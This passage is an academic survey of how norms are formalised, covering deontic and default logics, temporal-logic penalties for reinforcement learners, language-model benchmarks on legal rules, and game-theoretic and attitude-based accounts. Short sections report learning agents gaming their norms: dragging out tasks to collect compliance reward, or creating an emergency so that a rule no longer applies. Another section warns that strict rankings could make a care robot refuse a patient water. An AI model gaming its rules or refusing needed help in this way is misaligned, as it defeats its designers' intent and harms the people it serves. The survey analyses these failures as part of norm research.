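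The same device allows exceptions. "Given that it is 5am, she ought not to run the blender" does not imply "given that it is 5am and a sick child needs blended food, she ought not to run the blender", since the best 5am worlds probably contain no sick child. But the device gives exceptions the same form as contrary-to-duty obligations, such as "given that she has blended at 5am, she ought to apologise", even though the exception excuses the noise and the duty to apologise arises because the noise was wrong.

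Jones still needs to know what he ought to do now. If he may combine OB(¬*t* | ¬*g*) with the fact that he isn't going, he ought not to tell them. If he may also combine OB(*t* | *g*) with his obligation to go, he ought to tell them, which brings back the contradiction. Bengt Hansson proposed in 1969 that the condition should describe what is settled, meaning what has happened and cannot be undone. *Defeasible Conditional Obligation in a Two-tiered Preference-based Semantics (Extended Version)* (2026) connects this with the principle that "ought" implies "can". Once it is too late for Jones to go, his obligations must be consistent with his not going, so he should not tell them. While he can still go, nothing is settled, and he should both go and tell them.

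### Norms as rules that take facts and return obligations

Another objection to SDL is that a norm such as "don't blend at 5am" is neither true nor false. *Reasoning in Non-Probabilistic Uncertainty* (2017) criticizes most deontic logics for ignoring this and joining norms with "and", "or" and "not" as if they were statements of fact. David Makinson and Leendert van der Torre's input/output logic (2000) avoids the problem by treating a norm as a pair (*a*, *x*), where the input *a* is a situation and the output *x* is what ought to be the case in it. The logic derives obligations from facts without using a formula to assert that the norm itself is true.

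Chisholm's norms become the three pairs (⊤, *g*), (*g*, *t*) and (¬*g*, ¬*t*), where ⊤ is always true, so the first norm applies in every situation. The input is ¬*g*. In the simplest version of the logic, the output contains *g* and ¬*t*, the conclusions of the two norms whose inputs hold. Stronger versions feed outputs back in as inputs, so the obligation to go triggers the norm (*g*, *t*). *A Reduction of Input/Output Logics to SAT* (2025) shows that the output then becomes inconsistent.

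Makinson and van der Torre remedied this by adding constraints. Their procedure removes just enough norms to make the output consistent with the facts. In the Jones example, it removes (⊤, *g*), and the remaining norms yield ¬*t*, the sensible advice. If there are several ways to remove just enough norms, a cautious version keeps only the obligations that all of them support.

The advice is right, but the output no longer includes the obligation to go, as if someone had released Jones from it. *A geometrical view of I/O logic* (2019) notes that dropping the broken obligation is standard practice in input/output logic, and that a system also needs a way to distinguish a violation from an exception. A designer can recover the violation by also keeping the unconstrained output, which contains *g*. Because the facts contain ¬*g*, comparing the two shows that Jones has done something wrong.

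### A sick child at 5am

John Horty's default logic, which builds on the one Raymond Reiter introduced in 1980, handles exceptions by ranking the rules. A default is a rule of the form *X* → *Y* that gives a reason for *Y* when *X* holds, but not a conclusive one. *Acting for the Right Reasons* (2024) sets out Horty's version as a triple ⟨*W*, *D*, <⟩, where *W* is a set of facts, *D* is a set of defaults, and δ < δ′ means that δ′ has the higher priority.

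A scenario is a set of defaults that a reasoner might act on. Take the facts together with the conclusions of the defaults in the scenario. Relative to these, a default is:

- triggered if its premise follows;
- conflicted if the opposite of its conclusion follows;
- defeated if a triggered default of higher priority has a conclusion that, given the facts, rules out its own.

*Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) calls a default binding if it is triggered and neither conflicted nor defeated. A scenario is proper if it contains exactly the defaults that are binding in it. (Horty adds a condition to exclude defaults that support only each other, but it makes no difference in this example.) A person ought to do what the proper scenario supports.

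The blender norm and its exception need two defaults:

- QUIET: it is 5am → she does not run the blender.
- FEED: a sick child urgently needs blended food → she runs the blender.

FEED has the higher priority. On an ordinary morning, *W* contains only "it is 5am", which triggers only QUIET. The proper scenario is {QUIET}, so she ought not to run the blender. Adding the sick child to *W* triggers both defaults, and there are four scenarios to check.

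| Scenario | What happens | Binding defaults | Proper? |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither | FEED defeats QUIET | FEED | no |
| QUIET | FEED defeats QUIET; QUIET's conclusion conflicts with FEED | none | no |
| FEED | FEED defeats QUIET, and its conclusion conflicts with QUIET | FEED | yes |
| both | each conclusion conflicts with the other default | none | no |

Only {FEED} is proper, so the parent ought to run the blender. QUIET is still triggered, and the model records that a stronger reason outweighed the reason to be quiet. That record could be useful to a system that has to explain its decision to the neighbours. FEED is not triggered for the tenant who just wants a smoothie, so she violates the norm by running the blender, while the parent does not.

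This works only if the program computes its verdict before adding the act to the facts. If *W* already includes the fact that the blender is running, QUIET is conflicted and the obligation to be quiet disappears, much as Jones's obligation did.

Only the priority resolves the conflict. Without it, {QUIET} and {FEED} would both be proper scenarios. On one of Horty's two accounts, the parent would then face a dilemma, with an obligation to blend and another not to. On the other, she has only the obligations that every proper scenario supports, so she would have no obligation either way.

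Priorities can also depend on the situation. A further default could make QUIET outrank FEED if the child can safely wait until seven. Variable priorities are part of Horty's answer to moral particularists, who deny that a reason must count the same way in every case.

FEED makes blending obligatory, but some emergencies only make an act permissible. Defeasible deontic logic, which Horner, Mateis and colleagues (2025), in *From Legal Texts to Defeasible Deontic Logic via LLMs*, use for legal rules, can express the weaker exception. It marks conclusions as obligatory [O], forbidden [F] or permitted [P]:

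- quiet: early(X) ⇒ [F] blend(X)
- feed: early(X), sickChild(X) ⇒ [P] blend(X)
- feed > quiet

To prove that blending is permitted, the program finds a rule for that conclusion whose conditions hold. It then shows that each rule for the opposite conclusion either does not apply or is defeated by a superior rule. The parent may blend the food, but she does nothing wrong if she mashes it by hand.

### The parts of a norm

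In these logics, the modeller decides what information a norm should include. The political scientists Sue Crawford and Elinor Ostrom addressed that question in 1995 with their institutional grammar, which divides statements about shared conduct into five parts.

| Part | What it specifies | Blender rule |
|---|---|---|
| Attributes | whom the statement covers | everyone in the building (implied) |
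| Deontic | may, must or must not | must not (a strong reading of "rude") |
| Aim | the action or outcome | running a blender |
| Conditions | when, where and how | at 5am |
| Or else | the penalty for non-compliance | none |

A statement's type depends on which parts it contains. "People in this building don't run blenders at 5am" has attributes, an aim and conditions, and Crawford and Ostrom call it a shared strategy. Adding "must not" makes it a norm, and adding "or pay a £50 fine" as well makes it a rule. They reserve "or else" for penalties that the group has agreed on and that someone has the job of imposing. A neighbour knocking on the wall would not count, so they would still class the "must not" version as a norm even if everyone in the building knocked.

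The grammar helps find gaps, such as the missing attributes in the blender sentence. But it has no inference rules or priorities, so exceptions have to be written into the conditions. These soon become unwieldy, as in "At 5am, unless a sick child needs food, unless the food can be mashed by hand".

### Deadlines and learning agents

Many norms have deadlines as well as conditions. Linear temporal logic describes sequences of moments, with operators for "at the next moment", "eventually" (written ♢), "always" and "until" (written U). Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler (2026), in *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, accept the view that no formula of this logic faithfully represents an obligation. Alechina and Dastani (2016), in *Expressibility of Norms in Temporal Logic*, reply to an earlier version of the argument for this view. They argue that it refutes only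 one bad translation, which reads "obligatory" as "always true" and "permitted" as "eventually true".

For building agents, the two sides can largely avoid the dispute by writing formulas for violations instead of obligations. Take two norms about noise:

- After quiet hours begin (*n*), no blending (*b*) until morning (*m*). The violation is ♢(*n* ∧ (¬*m* U *b*)): at some point quiet hours begin, and the blender runs before morning comes.
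- After waking a neighbour (*w*), apologise (*a*) before evening (*e*). The violation is ♢(*w* ∧ (¬*a* U *e*)): at some point she wakes a neighbour, and evening comes without an apology.

The apology norm is a contrary-to-duty obligation, but it causes no paradox in this form because it is another pattern of events to watch for.

De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues (2018), in *Foundations for Restraining Bolts*, used temporal formulas to control agents that learn by trial and error which policy earns the most reward. The name comes from a device that keeps droids obedient in *Star Wars*. Their agent earned extra reward for satisfying a formula. This suits norms badly, because an agent also complies with a norm when nothing triggers it, and it can learn to drag out its task to collect more reward for compliance. Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, in *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn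 Normative Behaviour*, therefore punish violations instead. The method has four steps:

1. Convert each violation formula into a finite automaton, a simple machine that reads what happens at each moment and reaches a final state when the violation is complete.
2. Add the automaton's current state to the agent's description of the world, so that its policy can depend on whether quiet hours have begun.
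3. Subtract a penalty *r*ᵢ from the agent's reward whenever the automaton for norm *i* reaches its final state.
4. Reset the automaton, so that it can detect the next violation.

Whether a penalty changes behaviour depends on its size. In the earlier example, Ana gains 2 from an early smoothie and 1 from a later one. A penalty of 0.5 would still leave her better off blending early, while a penalty of 1.5 would make her wait. Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan calculate suitable penalties automatically from a ranking of the norms. They also prove that if every state offers an action that is best for all the norms at once, some policy minimises the expected violations of every norm, with later violations given less weight.

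In a "vegan" version of the arcade game Pac-Man, Pac-Man must not eat ghosts. *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints* (2023) reports that an agent that gave compliance a low weight generally ignored this ban and ate around two ghosts per game. The paper's own method was a supervisor program that checks the agent's conduct against logical rules. The study trained the agent on 250 games and evaluated the supervisor on 1,000 games from the same starting position. Such a supervisor keeps the norms separate from the rewards, so nobody has to find the right penalty. Its rules were not temporal formulas, however, so the experiment provides little evidence about how well an agent handles deadlines.

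### Language models as translators and reasoners

Language models could reduce the work of writing formal rules. Horner and colleagues gave several models the complaint-handling sections of an Australian telecommunications code and compared their output with 52 rules that experts had written. A fine-tuned GPT-4o scored best overall. It produced 45 rules, 36 of which matched an expert rule in both conditions and conclusion (80% precision, 69% recall). The models labelled obligations, permissions and prohibitions correctly here, so their errors mostly involved conditions and missing rules.

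One error that Horner and colleagues describe involves exceptions. Under the code, a supplier may close a complaint only if the customer consents or certain clauses have been complied with. One output listed four cases in which closing was permitted but left out the rule that closing a complaint is otherwise prohibited.

Matching the experts may also be the wrong goal. Horner and colleagues cite an experiment in which three experienced coders translated the same parts of the Australian Copyright Act. The coders agreed in meaning on about 3% of the rules when working independently, and on 26% to 53% after settling on a shared vocabulary. Because these figures come from a different text, they are not directly comparable with the models' scores, but they suggest that some of the models' "errors" are legitimate readings that another expert might have chosen.

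*DeonticBench* (Dou, Brena and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can apply rules to cases. The benchmark has 6,232 tasks on American taxes, airline baggage fees, housing law and immigration appeals. A model could answer directly or write a program in Prolog, a language for facts and rules, for a separate solver to run. The table gives the best result among the eight general-purpose models on the hard subset of each domain. The scores are accuracy for tasks with numerical answers and, for the others, macro-F1, an average over the two possible answers.

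| Domain | Hard tasks | Best score | Model and method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax, amount owed | 35 | 44.4 | o3, Prolog |
| Baggage fees | 80 | 90.8 | o3, Prolog with examples |
| Tax, true or false | 30 | 70.0 | Claude Sonnet 4.5, direct |
| Immigration appeals | 28 | 71.5 | GPT-5.1, direct |
| Housing law, yes or no | 78 | 46.8 | GPT-5.1, Prolog with examples |

Dou and colleagues conclude that all the models struggle on the hard subsets, but the baggage result doesn't fit this very well. The same model scored only 18.5 on baggage when it had to write Prolog without examples, so its main difficulty seems to have been knowing how to encode the policy. Writing a program didn't always help. It raised GPT-5.1's score on housing law from 18.4 to 46.8, but lowered its score on true-or-false tax questions from 54.0 to 28.7. Many of the programs ran without errors but gave the wrong answer.

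The subsets are small, with margins of error often above 15 points, and newer models may do better. The reference programs may also contain wrong rules. Language models wrote them, and Dou and colleagues kept any program that ran and gave the right answer. A program with the wrong rules can still answer a yes-or-no question correctly.

Ozeki and colleagues tested models from 2024 on simpler inferences like those of SDL. GPT-4o answered 84.2% of the 640 problems correctly, and 97.0% when the prompt included worked examples. Without examples, it did much better when the sentences agreed with common sense (94.0%) than when they contradicted it (72.3%), so its judgement of an argument's form depended partly on the argument's content.

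Most of the models did poorly on the inference from obligation to permission (axiom D), but flaws in the questions explain part of this. In one problem, the model must decide whether "You must take care of your health" implies "You can choose to take care of your health". GPT-4o answered no, because "can choose to" suggests that the matter is optional. Most English speakers would probably agree. The answer key also marks the inference in Ross's paradox as invalid because people find it odd, although it is valid in SDL, so a model that reasoned strictly by SDL would lose marks.

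These tests cover explicit legal rules and textbook inferences. No statute addresses the example of the blender and the sick child, so a model that translated the rule of thumb would have to supply the exceptions itself.

### Who writes the rules, who ranks them and how long it takes

Horner and colleagues report that an experienced coder can encode only four or five pages of law a day. Informal norms may take even longer to encode, because there is no text to start from. Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, points out that designers often have to write norms by hand, along with the reasons that suspend or reinstate them. For example, a sick child suspends the norm against running the blender, and a potato masher in the drawer may reinstate it. Alcaraz proposes an algorithm that extracts such reasons from data.

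Whoever writes the rules also decides what the basic terms mean. The hardest question in the blender case is whether the child's need is urgent enough, and the formal derivation takes the answer as given. An agent may also exploit the way its designers wrote the exceptions. Alcaraz describes "norm avoidance", in which a learning agent games its norms, for instance by creating a situation in which a norm no longer applies. An agent that is penalized for breaking the quiet rule, but not for creating an emergency, has an incentive to create one.

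Strict rankings also cause problems, because no gain on a lower norm can make up for any loss on a higher one. Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler warn that in a risky environment this can lead an agent to abandon its task and all its other norms to slightly reduce the chance of breaking the top one. If "never wake the neighbours" came first, a care robot in a thin-walled building might refuse to fetch a patient water at night. Neufeld and her colleagues prefer a looser ranking, in which a large improvement on a lower norm can outweigh a marginal loss on a higher one. Someone still has to decide what counts as large, and a landlord and a parent would probably choose differently.

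Computation can also become slow. With two defaults there were four scenarios to check, but with 20 there would be about a million, and with 50 about 10¹⁵. Good algorithms avoid checking them all, but Georg Gottlob proved in 1992 that the central questions in Reiter's default logic are, in the worst case, even harder than NP-complete problems (assuming, as most computer scientists do, that certain complexity classes are distinct). Defeasible logic is much faster. Michael Maher showed in 2001 that in its basic form, computing time grows only in proportion to the size of the rule set.

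Learning agents need more computation when they track many norms at once. Ten norms whose automata have three states each can multiply the number of situations an agent has to learn about by 3¹⁰, or 59,049. Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler therefore replace the usual table of situations with a neural network. The algorithm that calculated penalties from a ranking doesn't work at that scale, so they search for suitable penalties by training agents and observing their behavior.

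## Norms as mutual expectations in games

A rule in a logic program constrains an agent because a designer put it there. Tenants in a block of flats may keep quiet until seven without any designer imposing the rule. Game theorists explain this by the tenants' expectations of one another. Each tenant keeps quiet partly because of what she believes the others will do and think, and her silence gives the others reason to hold the same beliefs.

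### Conventions and dilemmas

The basic concept is the Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices in which nobody could do better by changing only their own. Lewis used it to analyse conventions, including what two people do when their telephone call cuts off. If both ring back, both find the line engaged, and if both wait, neither gets through. They succeed if the original caller rings and the other waits, or the reverse. The game therefore has two good equilibria with equal payoffs, and people choose between them based on what they expect each other to do. If the original caller rang back the last few times, each person expects the same again and acts on that expectation, which confirms it. Lewis added that these expectations are common knowledge, meaning that everyone has them, knows that the others have them, and so on.

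Edna Ullmann-Margalit's 1977 book *The Emergence of Norms* also covers situations in which everyone ends up worse off by following self-interest. The standard case is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. They get 3 each if both cooperate and 2 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other gets 1. Whatever the other player does, a player gets 1 more by defecting than by cooperating. Mutual defection is therefore the only equilibrium, although both players would prefer mutual cooperation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ullmann-Margalit held that such situations generate the norms that solve them, backed by sanctions.

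The weakness of explaining norms by a group's needs is that a group can need a norm without getting one, and can have norms that do it no good. Bicchieri and Sontuoso, in *Game theoretic accounts of norms*, cite Kenneth Arrow's models of job discrimination, in which employers could have profited by hiring cheaply from a group that suffered discrimination, but discriminatory norms stopped them. To cover such cases, an account has to start from the motives of the people who follow a norm, whether or not the norm benefits them.

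### Bicchieri's conditions

The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri has developed the best-known account of this kind. Bicchieri (2005), in *A taste for fairness*, considers a rule R for situations of type S. These must be mixed-motive games, in which the players' interests conflict but they could also gain jointly. R is a social norm in a population if a sufficiently large part of it consists of people who each meet two conditions:

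1. Contingency: she knows that R exists and applies to situations of type S.
2. Conditional preference: she prefers to conform to R in such situations, provided that
   - (a) she believes that enough people conform to R (an empirical expectation), and
   - (b) she believes that enough people expect her to conform (a normative expectation), or (b′) she believes that enough people expect her to conform, prefer that she does, and may sanction her behaviour.

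In (b), "expect" means "think she ought to", not "predict that she will". Condition (b) is enough without (b′), so this definition, unlike Axelrod's, covers norms that nobody enforces.

A norm can exist without anyone following it, as with the Ik's norm of sharing. People follow a norm only if enough of those who meet the conditions also have the required expectations. How many is enough varies by norm and from person to person.

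Few people go through such a list before deciding not to make a noise. In *The Rules We Live By*, the first chapter of her 2006 book *The Grammar of Society*, Bicchieri calls the definition a "rational reconstruction" and says that much conformity is automatic. The beliefs behind it become apparent only when something contradicts them. She suggests asking a habitually truthful person whether he would keep telling the truth if he found that other people systematically lied. If he would not, his preference for honesty was already conditional on expecting others to be honest.

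Social norms differ from moral rules, which a person may keep whatever others do. One tenant might stay quiet at 5am even if everyone else in the building were running blenders, while her neighbour would start using one too within a week. On Bicchieri's account, only the neighbour is following a social norm, though an observer would see no difference between them on a morning when the building is quiet.

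In *Social Norms and Social Practices*, Lawless objects to the whole approach, arguing that individuals' attitudes and preferences are not more basic than social norms.

### A number for sensitivity to a norm

Bicchieri also turns the account into a formula for what a player wants. Let *s* be the combination of everyone's choices, πᵢ(*s*) the material payoff to player *i*, and *N*ⱼ(*s*₋ⱼ) the choice that the norm requires of player *j*, given what the others do. Player *i*'s utility is then

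*U*ᵢ(*s*) = πᵢ(*s*) − *k*ᵢ × max {πₘ(*s*₋ⱼ, *N*ⱼ(*s*₋ⱼ)) − πₘ(*s*), 0}

The maximum ranges over every player *j* to whom the norm applies and every other player *m*. The expression in brackets compares *m*'s actual payoff with the payoff *m* would have received if *j* had conformed. A player's utility is her payoff minus *k* times the largest loss that any violation causes to someone other than the violator. The number *k*, which is zero or more, measures how sensitive she is to this particular norm.

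Suppose Ana and Ben face the prisoner's dilemma above, under a norm of cooperating with people who cooperate. The norm requires nothing of someone whose partner defects. The table gives Ana's utility.

| Ana | Ben | Ana's payoff | Largest loss from a violation | Ana's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cooperates | cooperates | 3 | none | 3 |
| defects | cooperates | 4 | 2 (Ben gets 1 instead of 3) | 4 − 2*k* |
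| cooperates | defects | 1 | 2 (Ana gets 1 instead of 3) | 1 − 2*k* |
| defects | defects | 2 | none | 2 |

If Ana expects Ben to cooperate, cooperating gives her 3 and defecting gives her 4 − 2*k*, so she cooperates when *k* is greater than 1/2. If the same is true of Ben, mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium. Bicchieri describes this as the norm turning a mixed-motive game into a coordination game.

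Mutual defection is still an equilibrium. If Ana expects Ben to defect, she gets 2 by defecting and 1 − 2*k* by cooperating, so no value of *k* makes cooperating better. A high *k* makes cooperating worse, because the formula also subtracts utility for violations that she suffers. Two people who care a great deal about the norm can therefore keep defecting forever because each expects the other to defect.

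Ana may also be unsure about Ben. With *k* = 1, cooperating is better for her only if she thinks the chance that he will cooperate is above 3/4. A larger *k* lowers this threshold towards 1/2 but never below it. The account does not explain how a group comes to hold one set of expectations rather than the other. Modellers use simulations to study this question.

The main alternatives to the formula are models in which people simply dislike unequal outcomes, and the two often predict the same behavior. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and if the other rejects the division, both get nothing. If the norm is an equal split of $10, a responder with *k* = 1 accepts only offers above $2.50. This agrees reasonably well with experiments in the United States and elsewhere, where responders reject offers below 20% about half the time, but a model with a suitable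 degree of dislike for inequality would predict the same thing.

The theories make different predictions when the context changes but the payoffs stay the same. Responders accept lower offers when they know that a random device chose the division, and also when the experimenter labels the players "seller" and "buyer". Bicchieri argues that such cues change which norm people think applies, while their sensitivity to norms stays the same.

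In an experiment by Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Kuang, participants chose between keeping $6 while another person got $1, and an equal split of $5 each. The equal split was chosen by 74%. In a second version, participants did not know whether the other person would get $1 or $5, but could find out at no cost, and 56% took the $6 without looking. If the same norm applied in both versions, the equal split implies a *k* above 0.25, and taking the money without looking implies a *k* below it. Bicchieri concludes that people avoided looking so that the norm would not come into play. This is plausible, but she inferred the change in the norm from the behaviour it was meant to explain. A theory is hard to refute if the norm can be adjusted after each result, so norms need to be measured separately.

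### Norms as signals

The economist Herbert Gintis proposed that a norm works more like a traffic light than a preference. It signals what people should do, and each person does best to obey as long as the others do. Game theorists call this a correlated equilibrium.

Suppose two tenants share a washing machine and both want it on Saturday morning. Using it alone is worth 3, and waiting while the other uses it is worth 1. If both turn up, or both stay away, they get nothing. Without any signal, they could settle on the same person always going first. If neither will accept that, the only other equilibrium is for each to turn up with probability 3/4, which gives them an average of 0.75 each. Now suppose someone pins up a rota that gives them alternate Saturdays. A tenant goes when it is her turn because she expects the other to stay away, and waits when it isn't because she expects the machine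 to be in use. Each now averages 2, and neither needs any sensitivity to norms to follow the rota.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Francesco Guala's 2016 work similarly treats institutions as correlated equilibria in games where others were possible. This explains why the content of so many rules seems accidental, since a different rule, such as a rota by surname, would have worked just as well.

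But a signal alone cannot produce cooperation in a single prisoner's dilemma, because a player who cares only about her payoff gets more by defecting whatever the other player does. Gintis accepted that some norms work only if people are disposed to follow them even when this lowers their own payoff, which brings back something like *k*. The signalling account works best for queues, rotas and rights of way, while Bicchieri's account better fits the blender rule, which requires people to give something up.

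### Setting the two expectations against each other

Bicchieri's definition requires both kinds of expectation, so it matters what people do when the two conflict. *Do the right thing* (Bicchieri and Xiao, 2007) tested this with the dictator game, in which one player divides a sum of money and the other must accept the split. Some groups of dictators learned that most earlier participants had been generous, and others that most had been selfish. Other groups learned what most earlier participants had said one ought to do, and still others received both kinds of information.

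Either kind of message changed the dictators' expectations and choices when nothing contradicted it. When the two messages conflicted, only the one about behaviour had an effect. Dictators' expectations about what others would do predicted their own choices, while their beliefs about what others approved of had no significant influence.

The definition predicts half of this result. Someone who hears that most people approve of generosity but act selfishly lacks the empirical expectation, so she has no reason to be generous. Someone who hears that most people give generously but think selfishness is proper lacks the normative expectation, so the definition gives her no reason to be generous either. If she gives anyway, she seems to be copying others rather than following a social norm in Bicchieri's sense. Messages about approval may also have worked partly by changing beliefs about behaviour,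 because people who hear that others endorse sharing will probably guess that others share too.

A survey by Bicchieri and Dana supports the same conclusion. They asked 126 people about an imaginary dictator dividing $10. Of these, 68.3% said an equal split was fair, yet almost 56% expected the most common choice to be keeping everything. When respondents could veto particular divisions, their beliefs about what was common predicted whether they vetoed any, but their opinions about what was fair did not. However, no real money changed hands, which may have made people more willing to veto.

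Normative expectations seem to matter more when a violation would be visible. In a 2010 experiment by Bicchieri and Alex Chavez, described in the Stanford entry, proposers in an ultimatum game could choose a $5–$5 split, an $8–$2 split in their own favour, or a coin toss between the two. Most participants believed that others considered both the equal split and the coin toss fair. Proposers tossed the coin most often when responders would know about it. When responders could not tell a coin toss from a deliberate choice, proposers most often chose the $8–$2 split directly. However, responders could reject offers, so proposers may have been trying to avoid rejection as much as to respect anyone's view of fairness.

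### Paying people to match each other

Krupka and Weber (2013), in *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games*, measure a norm before looking at behaviour. They describe a situation and ask people to rate each possible action on a four-point scale from "very socially inappropriate" to "very socially appropriate". Raters earn a bonus if their rating of a randomly chosen action matches the most common rating in their session, so giving a personal opinion pays only if others share it. The raters are playing a coordination game, like Lewis's telephone callers, and a shared norm is the obvious thing for them to coordinate on.

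Unlike the Social Chemistry workers, who guessed at public agreement, these raters earn more if they guess correctly about the other people in the room. The method still measures what a group believes about itself, and that belief may be wrong, as with Dawes's landlords.

In the main study, 199 people in Pittsburgh and Michigan rated one of two versions of the dictator game. In the standard version, the dictator starts with $10 and may give some away. In the "bully" version, both players start with $5, and the dictator may give or take up to $5. Both versions allow the same final divisions. The table shows average ratings, from −1 (everyone chose "very inappropriate") to 1 (everyone chose "very appropriate").

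| Dictator and recipient end with | Standard | Bully |
|---|---|---|
| $10 and $0 | −0.80 | −0.90 |
| $9 and $1 | −0.64 | −0.83 |
| $8 and $2 | −0.44 | −0.67 |
| $7 and $3 | −0.16 | −0.38 |
| $6 and $4 | 0.14 | −0.09 |
| $5 and $5 | 0.87 | 0.93 |

Raters judge taking $1 to be worse than giving $4, even though both leave the recipient with $4. Their ratings also come in degrees, whereas under Bicchieri's *N* a single action is required and every other action is a violation, whose size depends on the loss it causes.

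From these ratings, Krupka and Weber predicted that the bully game would produce more equal splits, because small selfish gains lowered the appropriateness ratings more in that game. They also predicted that dictators who did not split equally would more often take everything. They then had 106 other people play one of the games for real money. Excluding the nine who gave away more than half, 17% split equally in the standard game and 37% in the bully game, which supports the first prediction well. The evidence for the second is weaker. Among dictators who left the recipient less than $5, 40% left nothing in the standard game and 52% in the bully game, but in each game that was 16 people. The difference is significant in a regression that controls for class size, though it would not be in a simple comparison of the counts.

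Krupka and Weber next estimated how much weight people gave to money and to appropriateness. Participants behaved as if they would give up $5.66 to take a very appropriate action instead of a very inappropriate one. In an earlier experiment, dictators could opt out of the game and keep $10, and the recipient would never learn that there had been a game. Data from that experiment gave almost the same figure, $5.68. Raters scored the appropriateness of opting out at −0.07, compared with −0.80 for playing the standard game and keeping everything. The option to opt out cut average giving by about half, which comes close to confirming Bicchieri's 2005 prediction that most people would act selfishly if the recipient did not know about the game.

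Krupka and Weber describe the willingness to pay for appropriateness as fairly constant. Their estimate from a third data set was only $2.67, less than half of either earlier estimate. But that data set covered 70 people, and the tests did not show a significant difference in the underlying weights, so the claim may still be right.

Erkut, Nosenzo and Sefton (2015), in *Identifying social norms using coordination games*, asked dictators, recipients and people with no stake in the game to rate the same acts, and found that the ratings did not depend on the rater's role. All of this evidence comes from laboratory games about dividing small sums of money, where the possible actions are few and everyone knows them.

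### The blender rule as a set of expectations

To put the blender rule in this form, let R be "don't run a blender before seven", let S be an early morning in a building with thin walls, and let the population be the tenants. Suppose Ana and Ben work early shifts on alternate days, and each wants a smoothie on working days. As before, a smoothie is worth 2 at 5am and 1 later, and being woken by the other's blender is worth −5. Over two days, each gets 1 if both keep quiet and −3 if both blend. If only one blends, that person gets 2 and the other gets −4.

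This is another prisoner's dilemma. If Ana expects Ben to keep quiet, her payoff is 1 for keeping quiet and 2 − 5*k* for blending, so she keeps quiet when *k* is above 1/5. If she expects him to blend, she blends too. So one building could be silent at 5am and another noisy, even if they have the same walls and equally considerate tenants.

The sentence "It is rude to run a blender at 5am" would have the same labels in both buildings, since the labels leave out compliance. The expectations model includes what tenants believe about compliance, so it can predict the effects of a change. If a few new tenants start blending early and the others notice, the others may stop keeping quiet too, even though nobody has changed their mind about what is rude. Bicchieri and Xiao's work suggests that a landlord who wanted to restore the quiet would do better to point out how many tenants are still quiet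 than to put up a notice about consideration.

Exceptions are harder to represent. A modeller could represent the sick child by raising the parent's payoff from blending to 10. She would then blend unless her *k* were very high, but under the formula she would still be a violator who found the violation worthwhile, just like a tenant who loves smoothies. The modeller could instead define S to exclude emergencies. This gives the right answer, but the modeller has to know the exceptions in advance, and the tenants have to agree on them.

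The largest omission is the reason for the rule. A rule that allowed blending at 5am only on Tuesdays would meet Bicchieri's conditions just as well, provided that it applied to the same kind of situation and enough tenants expected one another to follow it. Ana keeps quiet because the others do and because they think she should. If asked why they think so, most tenants would talk about sleep. The utility function includes Ben's lost sleep, as the 5 that multiplies *k*, but only to measure how bad a violation is once the norm is in place. When a violation lowers no one's payoff, such as wearing a bright hat to a funeral, the deduction is zero, so the formula gives the norm no weight. Krupka and Weber's ratings can cover the hat, but they don't explain why it gets the score it does.

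In *A Theory of Injunctive Norms*, Kimbrough and Vostroknutov (2021) try to derive such scores instead of measuring them. They rank highest the outcome that leaves players least dissatisfied overall, where a player's dissatisfaction depends on how much better off she could have been under other outcomes. Suppose Ben never blends and the dissatisfactions are simply added up. Ana's early smoothie leaves him 5 worse off than he might have been, while waiting leaves her only 1 worse off, so she ought to wait. This explanation is much closer to the reason a tenant would give, but a promise that Ana made to Ben last week still doesn't count unless breaking it changes somebody's payoff.

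## Norms as attitudes, sanctioning practices or learned patterns

Someone who calls her neighbour rude for running a blender at 5am is holding him to a standard, perhaps without ever having thought about what either of them gains or loses. Several accounts of norms start from this kind of criticism instead of from payoffs. They disagree about whether the norm consists of what people think of early blending, what they say and do about it, or habits of prediction they have learned from their culture.

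### Conformity, acceptance and shared attitudes

The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart held that a group has a social rule, rather than a shared habit, when most members not only conform to a pattern of conduct but also accept it. He later explained acceptance as a standing disposition to treat the pattern as a guide to one's own conduct and as a standard for criticism (quoted in Dietrich and Spiekermann 2026, *What are social norms?*).

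In their 2013 book *Explaining Norms*, Geoffrey Brennan, Lina Eriksson, Robert Goodin and Nicholas Southwood define norms by people's attitudes and don't require conformity. A principle is a norm in a group if a significant proportion of members hold the corresponding normative attitudes and a significant proportion know this. A norm can therefore survive even if many members secretly violate it. On this account, shared disapproval of noise would explain why a tenant wraps her blender in a towel to muffle it.

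Kaplan (2021), in *Attitude and Social Rules, or Why It's Okay to Slurp Your Soup*, defends a similar theory of table manners. For a rule to exist, enough people must judge particular acts proper or improper by whether they fit a pattern. That people judge this way is a descriptive fact, so the theory can explain a rule without assuming that anyone has a genuine reason to obey it. Kaplan retells a story in which the Shah of Persia drank from his finger bowl at a banquet. Queen Victoria, his host, had a good reason to break the rule about finger bowls and did the same.

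The philosopher G.J. Warnock raised a well-known objection. In Kaplan's version, everyone in a family avoids filling up on bread at all-you-can-eat dinners, thinks it unwise to do otherwise, and knows that the others agree. The theory implies that the family has a rule against filling up on bread, while many philosophers see only a shared opinion about strategy. Kaplan replies that it is a rule, but a "summary rule", a term from John Rawls. Such a rule summarizes how considerations that exist independently of it bear on a choice, so it can be mistaken. The family's rule would be mistaken if filling up on bread were wise, whereas a society whose manners require slurping makes no comparable mistake.

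Rules of thumb in the ethical sense are summary rules, and the blender rule seems to be partly one. It summarises facts about sleep, and would be mistaken in a building where everyone gets up at four. The exact hour in the rule is closer to table manners. Kaplan also denies that there is a rule against dipping credit cards in acid, because nobody has that pattern of behaviour in mind. A language model trained on rules of thumb could easily write such a rule, so its output alone is poor evidence that a group has the rule.

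### Norms made by communication

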